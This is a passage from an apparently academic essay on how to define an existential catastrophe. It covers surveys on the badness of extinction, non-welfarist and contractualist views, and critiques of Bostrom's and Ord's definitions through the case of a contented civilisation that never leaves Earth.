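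The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, and the last described that future as a utopia, much happier than today and without war or crime. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. The table shows the percentage of participants giving the expected ranking who judged extinction uniquely bad.

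| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | not used | not used |
| Sterilisation | 46.6 | 28.8 | not used | not used |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3 | 39.5 | not used | not used |
| Utopia | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus mostly on the immediate deaths and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder's effect supports this, since it roughly doubled the share in both countries. The sterilisation version, which comes closest to the painless extinction discussed here, also doubled the share in Britain, but the increase in the United States was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

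The answers are less informative about which axiology people hold. Half the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first difference after the reminder, which fits a person-affecting view. But a totalist who doubted that humanity would recover, or expected its future to be short, could choose it too. The jump in the utopia version counts against the strict person-affecting view, on which the quality of the future makes no difference. It fits the average and critical-level views as well as the total view, because all three favour survival when future lives are good enough. Participants in that version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have responded to that loss rather than to the lost happiness.

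The US and Oxford samples were replications within the original study. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of surveys that repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison with an 80 per cent catastrophe. In 2022, 69 per cent of 185 Americans said that extinction within a century would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66 per cent of 251 Americans in 2024. Between 6 and 9 per cent said that it would be good, and the rest said neither. The shares who said "bad" are somewhat lower than the 78 per cent in 2019, when participants could answer only bad or not bad. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they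 still thought the painless one bad.

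## Extinction judged without adding up welfare

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. According to Mogensen, the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about why that matters. The population theories in the previous section try to explain it by how well people's lives go. One can instead hold that extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to the number of happy lives, or deny that benefits to different people add up to a total. Either view makes it hard to define an existential catastrophe as a large drop in one quantity.

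### Humanity as something to preserve

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses the title phrase to mean the existence of other people after one's own death. He discusses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but people already alive can live out their normal lives. This is nearly the childless extinction of the previous section, except that nobody chose it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) explains that people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, and that Scheffler conjectures real people would also stop valuing many of their activities if they knew humanity was about to end. If he is right, much of what people do, from cancer research to keeping up a tradition, depends on later generations for its point. People then have a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't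 depend on how many future people there are or how happy they will be.

This psychological conjecture could be wrong, since someone might go on enjoying music and friendship while knowing that humanity was dying out. But Scheffler (2018) gives other arguments in *Why worry about future generations?*. Greaves's review of the book lists four kinds of reason, which Scheffler calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reasons of interest cover the dependence just described. Reasons of love and valuation rest on the idea that people normally want what they value to last, and people do value humanity and its traditions. Scheffler also leaves some role for beneficence, so he need not say that future people's welfare is irrelevant.

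On this account, an event could be a catastrophe even if nobody died and welfare did not fall. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that for Scheffler we are attached to a culturally and historically defined form of life, as well as to a biological species. If everyone forgot every language, custom and work of art, and built a new and equally happy culture from nothing, there would be no loss on the total view, but Scheffler could see an enormous one. But Knutzen argues that an attachment to existing things favours preservation, so Scheffler has little reason to object to a culture that never changes again, except on behalf of people whose own values are progressive.

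Reasons that come from attachments last only as long as the attachments do. Handfield's *A good exit* argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will be partial, arising from the projects and attachments of the last few generations, while the impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending it. A regime that taught its subjects to care about nothing beyond their own lives would remove some of Scheffler's reasons for saving them. Scheffler can answer this in part, because he also thinks that humanity has a value that gives people reasons regardless of their attachments.

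Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, languages and species arguably are. Responding properly to the final value of something that can last includes being disposed to help it last, though Christine Korsgaard pointed out to him that this may not hold for things that are brief by nature, such as concerts. He concludes that people have a moral reason to sustain humanity, even if adding happy people to the world is neutral. This is a reason to protect something valuable, not to produce as much of it as possible. On the total view, a permanent fall in population from ten billion to one billion would destroy 90 per cent of future value if lives went equally well. Frick need not be troubled by it, so long as the billion were flourishing.

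Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, so he could count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe. Whether he should also count the replacement of humans by machines with rich lives depends on what "humanity" means. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that people use the word to mean all the humans now living. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, independent of its members, and they often build the reasons for valuing humanity into the definition. Replacement would end humanity if it is a biological species, but the machines might carry it on if it is a tradition of thinking beings who pass on what they know.

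A third argument concerns what we owe to past people. Some people went beyond their duty and made great sacrifices because they reasonably expected others to achieve a greater good as a result. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that anyone who then fails to promote that good wrongs them. Past people made such sacrifices for future generations, so we would wrong them by letting humanity die out. Finneron-Burns questions whether this gives us a duty to make their sacrifices more worthwhile. If it does, losing a freedom that earlier generations died for would wrong them in the same way, even if later generations grew used to living without it.

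### Unfinished projects

Knutzen bases his own view on progress rather than preservation. He argues that humans, unlike other animals, build on what earlier generations learned, and that some of the projects this makes possible have a goal. The goal of science, for example, is the systematic comprehension of nature. Where a goal is valuable in itself, getting nearer to it is valuable too. Modern science is only a few centuries old, in a species about 300,000 years old, and it is far from finished. Extinction would be bad because it would stop this work.

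Knutzen distinguishes this progress-value from the perpetuation-value of things worth continuing without end, such as friendship and perhaps art. He also denies that progress-value reduces to welfare. Even if a unified theory of physical forces would make nobody better off, he finds the prospect of discovering it meaningful. He thinks there can be some reason to prefer a future with more discovery and less total welfare, though he does not say how strong that reason is.

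Justice plays no part in Knutzen's case for survival. He argues that ending hunger is a reason to feed people if there are people, but not a reason for there to be people, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be. His objection to leaving such projects unfinished would therefore not apply to an unjust world that kept making discoveries, although he would condemn that world on other grounds. It would apply to a permanent ban on research, however contented people were. Knutzen accepts that his argument would have no force if science and every other such project were complete, since extinction would then leave nothing unfinished. He offers it as one part of the explanation of why extinction is bad.

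Masny (2025) objects in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if humanity's history is meaningful in the way a single life is, its meaning gives people substantially different reasons from the ones Knutzen describes. A life can get its meaning from discovery, but also from painting or relieving suffering, which never have to be complete. If the same is true of humanity, its history could be meaningful without a goal, and finishing its projects would matter less.

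A religious ethic can supply a goal that people did not choose. Greaves cites Stefan Riedener, along with Scheffler, for a case against extinction that does not rest on welfare. Riedener argues from the theology of Thomas Aquinas, in which God made human beings to know and love him. Humanity pursues that purpose over many generations by growing in understanding and virtue, and it is nowhere near fulfilling it. Extinction soon would therefore be a failure to fulfill humanity's purpose, especially if human recklessness caused it. On this view, a dictatorship that stamped out religion forever would be a catastrophe, and so might a prosperous society that permanently lost interest in God, even though most secular theories imply nothing is wrong with such a society.

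### How much is the extra value worth?

All these authors can agree that welfare matters too, but Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that this creates a difficulty for them. Suppose a future contains 1,000 people, each with a life either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1), and humanity's survival is worth a further 100 for its own sake. Survival is then clearly better than extinction if all the lives are good, and worse if all of them are bad. The two are equally good when 450 lives are good and 550 are bad. If survival were worth 200 for its own sake instead of 100, they would be equally good at 400 good lives and 600 bad ones. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such answers.

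If survival stops being better than extinction as soon as total welfare is negative, then humanity's special value is no greater than the difference between a life just worth living and one just not worth living, which is hardly what Frick and Scheffler had in mind. Alternatively, survival and extinction could be "imprecisely equal" over some range, much like the incommensurable populations of the critical-range views. But that range must end somewhere, and Fanciullo thinks any end point would also be arbitrary. He concludes that we should prefer the view that only the welfare of future lives matters.

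His argument shows that the weight of the extra value is hard to determine, not that it is zero. Someone who counts only welfare also has to say how much pleasure makes up for an hour of agony, and that figure will look just as arbitrary. Still, the expected-value definition requires a figure, and a pluralist who says only that humanity matters "as well" has not provided one. Frick, for example, deliberately takes no stand on how weighty his reasons are.

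### Complaints that do not add up

Unlike pluralists, who add more things to the total, anti-aggregationists deny that morality works by totals. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man, Jones, who is trapped in great pain under electrical equipment at a television station. Rescuing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's and the viewers cannot combine their complaints.

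This fits his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People reject principles on their own behalf, so contractualists compare objections one person at a time. When the objections are equally strong, many contractualists favor the larger group, so they would save five lives rather than one. Under limited aggregation, weaker objections also count if they are close enough in strength to the strongest one on the other side.

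Suppose a government can use the same money either to reduce the risk that everyone dies this year by 0.1 percentage points, or to save 1,000 people who will otherwise certainly die of a disease. With 8 billion people alive, the first option saves 8 million lives on average. Anyone who adds up expected lives will choose it, because it saves 8,000 times as many on average, even without counting future generations.

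An ex ante contractualist compares each person's prospects. If the government reduces the extinction risk, each of the 1,000 can object that it left them to certain death. If it treats the 1,000, each of the 8 billion can object only to an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. That objection is about a thousand times weaker, and the contractualist does not add objections together, so the government should save the 1,000. Limited aggregation gives the same result unless an objection a thousand times weaker is close enough in strength to count.

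An ex post contractualist considers the objections that people end up with. If the extinction risk were instead an ordinary disease that gave each of the 8 billion a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, about 8 million people would almost certainly die without a vaccine that removed the risk. Nobody knows who they are, but each would lose a life, just as each of the 1,000 would. Their objections are equally strong, so the government should save the larger number by vaccinating.

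People's risks of dying in an extinction are not separate. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the government's precaution will save nobody, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it will save all 8 billion people. An ex post contractualist therefore needs a rule for objections that may never arise. She could discount each objection by the chance that anyone will have it, which again makes it a thousand times weaker than the objection of each of the 1,000. Or she could compare the numbers of equally strong objections in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes, which again gives 8 million against 1,000. The table shows the verdict under each choice.

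| Method | Vaccine or the 1,000? | Lower extinction risk or the 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up expected lives | Vaccine | Lower extinction risk |
| Ex ante contractualism | The 1,000 | The 1,000 |
| Ex post, discounting by the chance that anyone will object | Vaccine | The 1,000 |
| Ex post, counting objections in each outcome and averaging | Vaccine | Lower extinction risk |

The averaging rule gives the same verdict as simple addition, and many contractualists will suspect that the two are the same rule. The ex ante rule also faces an objection, because it lets 8 million people die to save 1,000 merely because nobody can name the 8 million. It also makes the verdict depend on how we divide up the decision. Suppose that each of a hundred projects would reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, but that carrying out any one of them would mean losing 1,000 lives. The rule rejects each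 project on its own. Together, though, the projects would reduce everyone's chance of dying by 10 points, with 100,000 lives lost. A supporter of limited aggregation may well think that a 10-point reduction in one person's risk of death is close enough to saving a life to count.

### What the dead and the unborn can object to

Counting the people who might live later greatly increases the aggregative total. With Thomas's figure of 10 million billion possible future lives, the precaution saves 10 trillion lives on average. The contractualist calculation stays the same if people who will never exist can have no objection.

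Finneron-Burns draws that conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She asks, as a contractualist, what could make it wrong to cause or allow extinction, and considers four answers. She does not think it would be wrong because it would prevent billions of people from existing. Nor does she think the loss of the species, or of rational life and its achievements, would make it wrong, because no individual can object on behalf of the species. But people now alive can object to painful or early deaths, and to the distress and loss of purpose they would suffer from knowing that they were the last. On her view, if everybody freely stopped having children and none of them minded, nobody would have done anything wrong. If Scheffler's conjecture about how the last generation would feel is right, though, some of them would probably mind a great deal.

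People living under a permanent dictatorship can object to it, unlike people who are never born. Their objection is complicated by the fact that a takeover changes who is born, so a subject of the regime may owe her existence to it. Contractualists can reply that the objection belongs to anyone in the position of a subject, whoever she turns out to be. On this view, a permanent dictatorship could wrong an enormous number of people, while a voluntary and painless extinction might wrong nobody.

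This does not mean that preventing a distant dictatorship has much priority. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), the philosopher Emma Curran argues that people typically have only very weak complaints if we neglect efforts to reduce catastrophic risks, whether we judge ex ante or ex post. A future person has only a tiny chance of benefiting from any one such effort, and the effort is also very unlikely to make the difference for anyone. The case for these efforts looks overwhelming because there could be so many future people, but an anti-aggregationist denies that large numbers can make up for weak individual complaints. Her argument would not apply to an asteroid that was certain to hit unless we deflected it, because each person would then have the strongest possible complaint.

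### Whether a theory needs a scale

The expected-value definition measures losses as fractions, so it needs possible futures to have values whose differences we can compare. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of prospects yields such values if it meets four conditions:

- Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good (completeness).
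- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- If A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A or some third prospect is better than one that gives B or the same third prospect with the same probabilities (independence).

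Given these conditions, we can assign a number to every outcome so that a better prospect always has a higher expected value. The numbers are fixed apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The fractions in the definition do not depend on that choice, so we can apply the definition using these numbers.

None of the conditions depends on welfare or on any particular reason for ranking one future above another, so Moorhouse and MacAskill can claim that a wide variety of moral views, including non-consequentialist ones, allow quantities of value. Someone who agrees with Knutzen might assign 100 to a free future in which science continues and 0 to extinction. If she thinks a comfortable future that permanently bans research is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the free future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, it is worth 30 on her scale. Imposing the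 ban then destroys 70 per cent of the value of the future, which makes it an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold. She can also believe that it would be wrong to break a promise or kill an innocent person to prevent the ban, because a rule about what people may do is compatible with a ranking of outcomes.

The claim does not cover everyone. Wolfendale argues in *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, that beauty, justice and utility may each allow fine comparisons without being comparable with one another. Someone who agrees might rank the comfortable future above a 20 per cent chance of the free one (with extinction otherwise), rank it below a 60 per cent chance, and have no answer in between. Her ranking is incomplete, and it only narrows the loss from the ban to between 40 and 80 per cent. The ban is therefore not a catastrophe at the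 90 per cent threshold, but at the 50 per cent threshold there is no fact of the matter. The definition still settles some cases for her, but it gives no answer in some of the cases that pluralists care about most.

Absolute priorities violate continuity. If no improvement could justify any added risk of extinction, no gamble between the free future and extinction is as good as the comfortable future, not even one with a 99.9999 per cent chance of freedom. We would have to rank prospects first by the chance of survival and use everything else only to break ties. Extinction would be the only existential catastrophe, and a tiny increase in its probability would be worse than a permanent dictatorship. Fanciullo regards the related idea that humanity's value outweighs any amount of misery as "grossly extreme", and none of the pluralists above seems to hold it.

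Limited aggregation can violate transitivity. On this view, it may be right to save 1,000 people from losing a leg instead of saving one life, because losing a leg is close enough in seriousness to dying to count. It may also be right to save a million people from breaking a finger instead of saving the 1,000 legs. But it is right to save one life instead of preventing any number of broken fingers. If these verdicts rank outcomes, the ranking is circular, and no assignment of numbers to the outcomes can reproduce it.

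A contractualist can say that she does not rank outcomes, since her theory is about what people owe each other. Wolfendale similarly complains that MacAskill's book slips from obligations to future people into the relative worth of states of affairs. Obligations and the worth of outcomes sometimes go together, as when we must choose between saving more lives and fewer. In other cases, such as breaking a promise to prevent a harm, it is not obvious that there is any quantity to compare.

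Greaves lets readers replace expected value with another decision theory's measure of prospects, which helps people who reject only independence. For example, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give less weight to the chance of a good outcome, perhaps by squaring its probability. The war in the first section cut the chance of the thriving future from 80 to 30 per cent, which destroyed 62.5 per cent of expected value. With the probabilities squared, the measure falls from 64 to 9, a loss of 86 per cent.

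Greaves's offer does not help someone whose theory has no measure of prospects to put into the definition. The ex ante contractualist has 8 billion separate prospects, one for each person, and refuses to combine them. She can still use the definition if she has views about which futures are better as well as about what people owe each other, and Scanlon says his theory covers only part of morality. She might then agree that extinction would destroy almost everything of value, and call it an existential catastrophe, but still think the government should spend the money on the 1,000.

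## A happy civilisation that never leaves Earth

Imagine that humanity builds a just and contented society of a few billion people, who live long, healthy lives and treat other species well. They decide never to settle space and to leave some technologies undeveloped, including any that would radically change human bodies or minds. Each generation agrees with the decision, and the society lasts about a billion years, until the warming Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

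Several critics say that the leading definitions of existential catastrophe count a happy civilisation's decision never to leave Earth as one, and that only someone with unusual values could accept that. They mainly mean totalist values. If a future matters in proportion to the number of happy people in it, a few billion people on one planet have only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

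### Technological maturity

Of the four definitions, Bostrom's comes closest to classifying the contented society as an existential catastrophe, because his category of permanent stagnation does not depend on how good life is. He divides the category into collapse without recovery, repeated collapse, and plateauing, where progress levels off far below technological maturity, as it does in this society.

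Maturity depends on what people are able to do, whether or not they do it. Suppose the society developed every technology, stored the designs in a library and went on living exactly as before. It would have reached maturity, so it could not have stagnated. It could still be a flawed realisation, a mature civilisation that secures little of the value it could have had, but to say so we would have to judge how valuable its way of life was. Two societies with the same daily life would therefore face different tests if only one of them had developed the technologies.

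Bostrom cares about maturity because a mature civilisation could settle space on a large scale, enhance human biology, and create minds that run on computers. He thinks that permanently ruling out such a transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He also argues, without relying on any picture of the best future, that we may be badly confused about what is valuable and should therefore preserve our ability to find out and to steer accordingly. This argument counts against a decision that binds all later generations, but much less against a society that stays on Earth and remains able to change its mind.

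His 2013 estimates of future lives show how much space settlement could add. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, it will have room for 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives, for a future in which biological humans settle the reachable universe. This assumes one habitable planet per thousand stars, each able to support a billion people for a billion years. If most future minds run on computers, the lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of life, or about 10⁵² lives.

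On the total view, if lives are equally good everywhere, even the smaller of the two space-settling futures is worth 10¹⁶ times as much as the contented society. If that future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the society scores a hundred-trillionth of a point. The decision to stay destroys most of the expected value even if settlement was unlikely. With a one-in-a-million chance of settlement, the expected number of future lives is 10²⁶, and the decision reduces it to 10¹⁶. The decision would destroy less than half of the expected value only if the chance of settlement had been below about 1 in 10¹⁶.

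### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that values like these have shaped the study of existential risk from the start. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and attribute three claims to it:

- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous amounts of utilitarian value, particularly because posthuman lives could be more fulfilling than ours.
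- Failing to realise this value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
- We have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid such a catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

They trace these claims to transhumanism, total utilitarianism, and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value, and strong longtermism is the view that in some situations the best choice is the one expected to be best for the very long-run future. They present the approach as an ideal type, so individual writers can depart from it in places.

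Their main test case is close to the contented society. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They expect most people to find it counterintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. But a totalist who accepts Bostrom's estimates must say that the two losses are almost the same size, since extinction loses 10³² lives and staying on Earth loses 10³² minus 10¹⁶. She can add that the difference is still 10¹⁶ good lives, about 100,000 times as many as there have been so far, which gives her a strong reason to prefer the contented society to extinction. However, someone who used the label "existential catastrophe" to set priorities would put nearly as much effort into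 preventing the society's decision as into preventing the war.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach is unrepresentative. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and infer that far fewer are total utilitarians. But consequentialism is a theory of right action, and the definitions require only an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better. A philosopher could think that more happy people make a better world and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was 30 to 33. That survey covered only members of one association, so it can't show how many other people would welcome a longer life or a sharper mind. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, nobody knows how much of the wider population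 would accept transhumanist premises.

Cremer and Kemp's other main worry is practical. Most estimates attribute the bulk of existential risk to new technologies, yet on Bostrom's definition giving up those technologies is also a catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilisation would mean we had fallen victim to an existential disaster. They object that this leaves humanity with a choice between dangerous progress and a loss that exists only by definition. A contented society that stays on Earth is a third option, but under Bostrom's definition it also counts as such a loss.

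The philosopher Émile Torres makes the charge more bluntly in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. Torres says that fulfilling "our potential", as Bostrom understands it, involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonising the universe, and filling it with people living happily in computer simulations. An existential risk is then anything that would prevent all this. Torres's test case is a world where medicine cures heart disease and Alzheimer's, people live to 95, and progress stops permanently around 2030. Eight billion people go on living well for a billion years, which for Bostrom counts as a catastrophe.

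In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres concludes that people should not care about existential risk "in the canonical sense". The article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that advanced AI would kill everyone. When someone asked him how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent this, he said that enough people should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The remark suggests that Yudkowsky, a prominent user of the concept, values human survival for the chance of reaching the stars. But people with no interest in the stars can also think that human extinction is much worse than a war with survivors. Frick, for example, could think this because he believes humanity is valuable for its own sake.

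### What the definitions leave open

The usual reply is that the definitions contain no theory of value. "Desirable", "value" and "potential" are placeholders, to be filled in by whichever theory is correct or whichever one the speaker holds. Two people can therefore use the same definition correctly and still disagree about whether the contented society's decision to stay on Earth is a catastrophe.

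Avital Balwit adds, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, that Torres quotes selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". He was working out what follows from utilitarianism, and according to Balwit he isn't a consequentialist. This is a good defence against the charge of preaching utilitarianism, but it doesn't address the category of permanent stagnation, which includes the contented society whatever ethical theory the reader holds.

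Haydn Belfield concedes more in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He thinks that many of the criticisms of Bostrom succeed, but that they don't apply to newer formulations, most prominently Ord's in *The Precipice*. Ord's definition does not include technological maturity. He proposes instead that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Whether to stay on Earth would be one of the questions for that discussion.

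In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, then something that merely locked in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an "irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". Someone who thinks the contented society is already close to the best that humanity could achieve can accept this conditional claim but deny that humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state.

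Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined in practice. They note that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on settling space and transforming human nature. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, without explaining why humanity would need farming, cities or writing to fulfil its potential. They say the reason is unclear for people who value virtue, freedom or equality above all. They prefer Bostrom's openness about his transhumanism, because readers can more easily correct for values a writer states.

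They also think Ord's plan is in the wrong order. To reduce the threats to our potential, we have to know roughly what that potential is, but the plan leaves that question until the threats are under control. We also can't put off every choice between values until then, because making the world safer will itself involve trade-offs, and they point to the arguments over COVID-19 as an example. They accept that some threats, such as an asteroid strike, would remove so many good options that nearly everyone can agree to prevent them. So the Long Reflection could begin after humanity had dealt with the threats everyone recognises. Ord's plan then looks workable for extinction but much less so for disputed cases like the contented society. A government that tried to guarantee that humanity could one day settle space would already have taken a side in that dispute.

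Another objection is that the definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment because they set no threshold for how much must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. The threshold hardly matters for the happy civilisation that never leaves Earth, because the loss is either almost total or almost zero, depending on the theory of value.

### Ord's reasons against renouncing technology

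Ord lists a world that completely renounces technological progress as an example of a "desired dystopia", an existential catastrophe that people willingly bring on themselves. His reason is that renouncing technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks", such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and it has nothing to do with the number of people.

We can roughly check this factual claim. Cremer and Kemp report Ord's best guess that natural hazards have between a 0 and 0.05 per cent chance of causing human extinction in any century. At the upper end, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average, far short of a billion. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 14 million per century. So Ord has a point, unless the true risk is very close to zero. Cremer and Kemp answer that the figures assume people today are as vulnerable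 as people in the Palaeolithic, and that we could develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without developing everything else. The contented society does this, so Ord's argument defeats only a complete renunciation of technology.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, extends the factual argument. It accepts that people planning for the cosmic future should consider the danger of creating great suffering, but it finds Torres's picture of endless conflict in space unpersuasive and warns that scepticism like Torres's could delay or prevent human flourishing there. If staying on Earth meant an early end for humanity, many people with no totalist sympathies would oppose it. But the contented society lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A billion years is short only compared with how long a civilisation among the stars might last,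 so the objection depends on how much longer than that humanity ought to continue. Someone who thinks we have a reason to sustain humanity for as long as possible could object to staying without appealing to the number of future lives. She would have less to object to if the society kept its rockets in working order and let the last generations decide whether to leave.

Ord also argues by analogy. He grants that it may seem odd to call something a catastrophe merely because it is far from optimal, but says that parents who decide not to educate their child may lock in a catastrophic future for her even though nobody suffers at the time. The analogy works best for a decision that binds descendants, who like the child had no say. But the child is harmed because she would have had a better life with an education, whereas if the society had chosen to expand, most of its future members would never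 have existed and different people would have lived instead. Each generation of the contented society also approves of the decision, much like an adult who has seen what a university offers and decides to stay on the farm. That adult may be making a mistake, but few people would call it a catastrophe.

### Numbers and quality

In the table below, we apply the expected-value definition to four events under several theories of value, to see how far the verdicts depend on totalism. Each event was unexpected and its outcome is certain, so the loss is a simple percentage.

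- The society decides to stay on Earth, when it would otherwise have settled space. The number of future lives falls from 10³² to 10¹⁶, all with a welfare of 40.
- A permanent tyranny takes over the contented society. There are still 10¹⁶ lives, but welfare falls from 40 to 5.
- Civilisation collapses for good, leaving ten million people at a time living wretchedly for a billion years. The 10¹⁶ lives at 40 become 10¹⁴ lives at 5.
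- Ten million people at a time give up farming and live contentedly as foragers. The 10¹⁶ lives at 40 become 10¹⁴ lives at 40.

The figures include only future people, and extinction has a value of zero. On the variable value view, each extra life adds less value than the one before, and the value function levels off at around a trillion lives (k = 10¹²).

| Theory | Staying on Earth | Permanent tyranny | Wretched collapse | Contented foragers |
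|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | almost 100% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Average view | 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| Variable value view | 0.01% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 1% |

The three theories agree that the tyranny and the wretched collapse destroy most of the future's value, so both are existential catastrophes at the 50 per cent threshold. At 90 per cent, the tyranny falls just short on all three theories, and the collapse qualifies only on the total view. The total view gives the opposite verdict to the other two on staying on Earth and on the foragers. "Collapse" therefore covers two different cases, the wretched one and the foragers' one. Cremer and Kemp are right that a long future without industry or agriculture need not be terrible, but anyone who thinks lives in it would be short, hungry and violent has reason to prevent it on almost any theory.

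A person can also condemn the tyranny without measuring welfare. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory*, draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who argued that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature itself. According to the chapter, even the total loss of political life that Arendt described in the camps fits Bostrom's definition, as a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. The potential the chapter describes is the capacity to act with others as a free person, which a regime can destroy completely no matter how few people it rules.

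Totalism condemns staying on Earth, and so does a critical-level view if life in space would be above the critical level. The verdict depends on whether a theory is scale-sensitive, meaning that it keeps giving substantial extra value to ever larger populations of equally happy people. The charge of hidden totalism is therefore slightly too narrow. Some theories that count every life still limit how good a future can be, and on those theories staying on Earth may lose little value.

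The table also assumes that life would be no better in space or with more technology. Transhumanists deny this. If enhancement would raise the welfare of an ordinary life from 40 to 4,000, a society that gave it up would lose 99 per cent of its potential value on the average view, even if its population stayed the same. The contented society's two decisions therefore raise separate disputes. Whether it was wrong not to settle space depends mainly on how much numbers matter, and whether it was wrong to leave some technologies alone depends mainly on how good enhanced lives would be. Cremer and Kemp's labels fit this division fairly well, since total utilitarianism supports the first complaint and transhumanism supports the second, and someone could hold either view without the other.

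So the placeholder reply is correct about the expected-value definition, which leads to opposite conclusions about the contented society depending on the theory of value we insert. It is also correct about Ord's definition, as long as his examples don't count as part of it. It is only partly correct about Bostrom's, because he fills one of the placeholders himself by making stagnation a separate class. Replacing "failure to reach technological maturity" with "failure to reach anything worth having" would fix this, but the class would then no longer have a purely descriptive test.

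The critics' objection to how the definition is used still stands. If almost everyone who estimates existential risks has similar values, their estimates and lists of threats will reflect those values even if the definition doesn't. Someone who would welcome the contented society can't tell from a single figure for existential risk how much of it comes from futures she would be happy to live in. Cremer and Kemp see the same influence in policy advice. Ord regards AI as the largest risk, but they say his recommendations favour research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. They suspect this reflects either a belief that progress is inevitable or a wish to have the technology.

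### Splitting the subject in four

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to stop building values into the concept of risk. They propose four separate fields:

- Extinction ethics asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
- Existential ethics asks how good or bad different forms of society are, now and in the deep future.
- The study of catastrophic risks asks what makes global catastrophes more likely.
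- The study of extinction risks asks what makes human extinction more likely.

The last two could proceed as sciences without waiting for agreement in the first two. Cremer and Kemp also suggest that existential ethics might start by specifying dystopias that most theories would reject, before attempting a shared account of potential. The tyranny and the wretched collapse in the table would be early candidates, but the contented society would not.

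This would make estimates easier to interpret, since people who disagree about the contented society can agree about the chance that a pandemic will kill everyone. But the division doesn't remove values from the science altogether, because choosing which beings to track is partly a judgement about whose survival matters. Cremer and Kemp focus on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, which they say we can study empirically, whereas Bostrom is concerned with Earth-originating intelligent life. If people gradually turned themselves into a different species, and were glad of it, researchers who tracked *Homo sapiens* would have to record an extinction.

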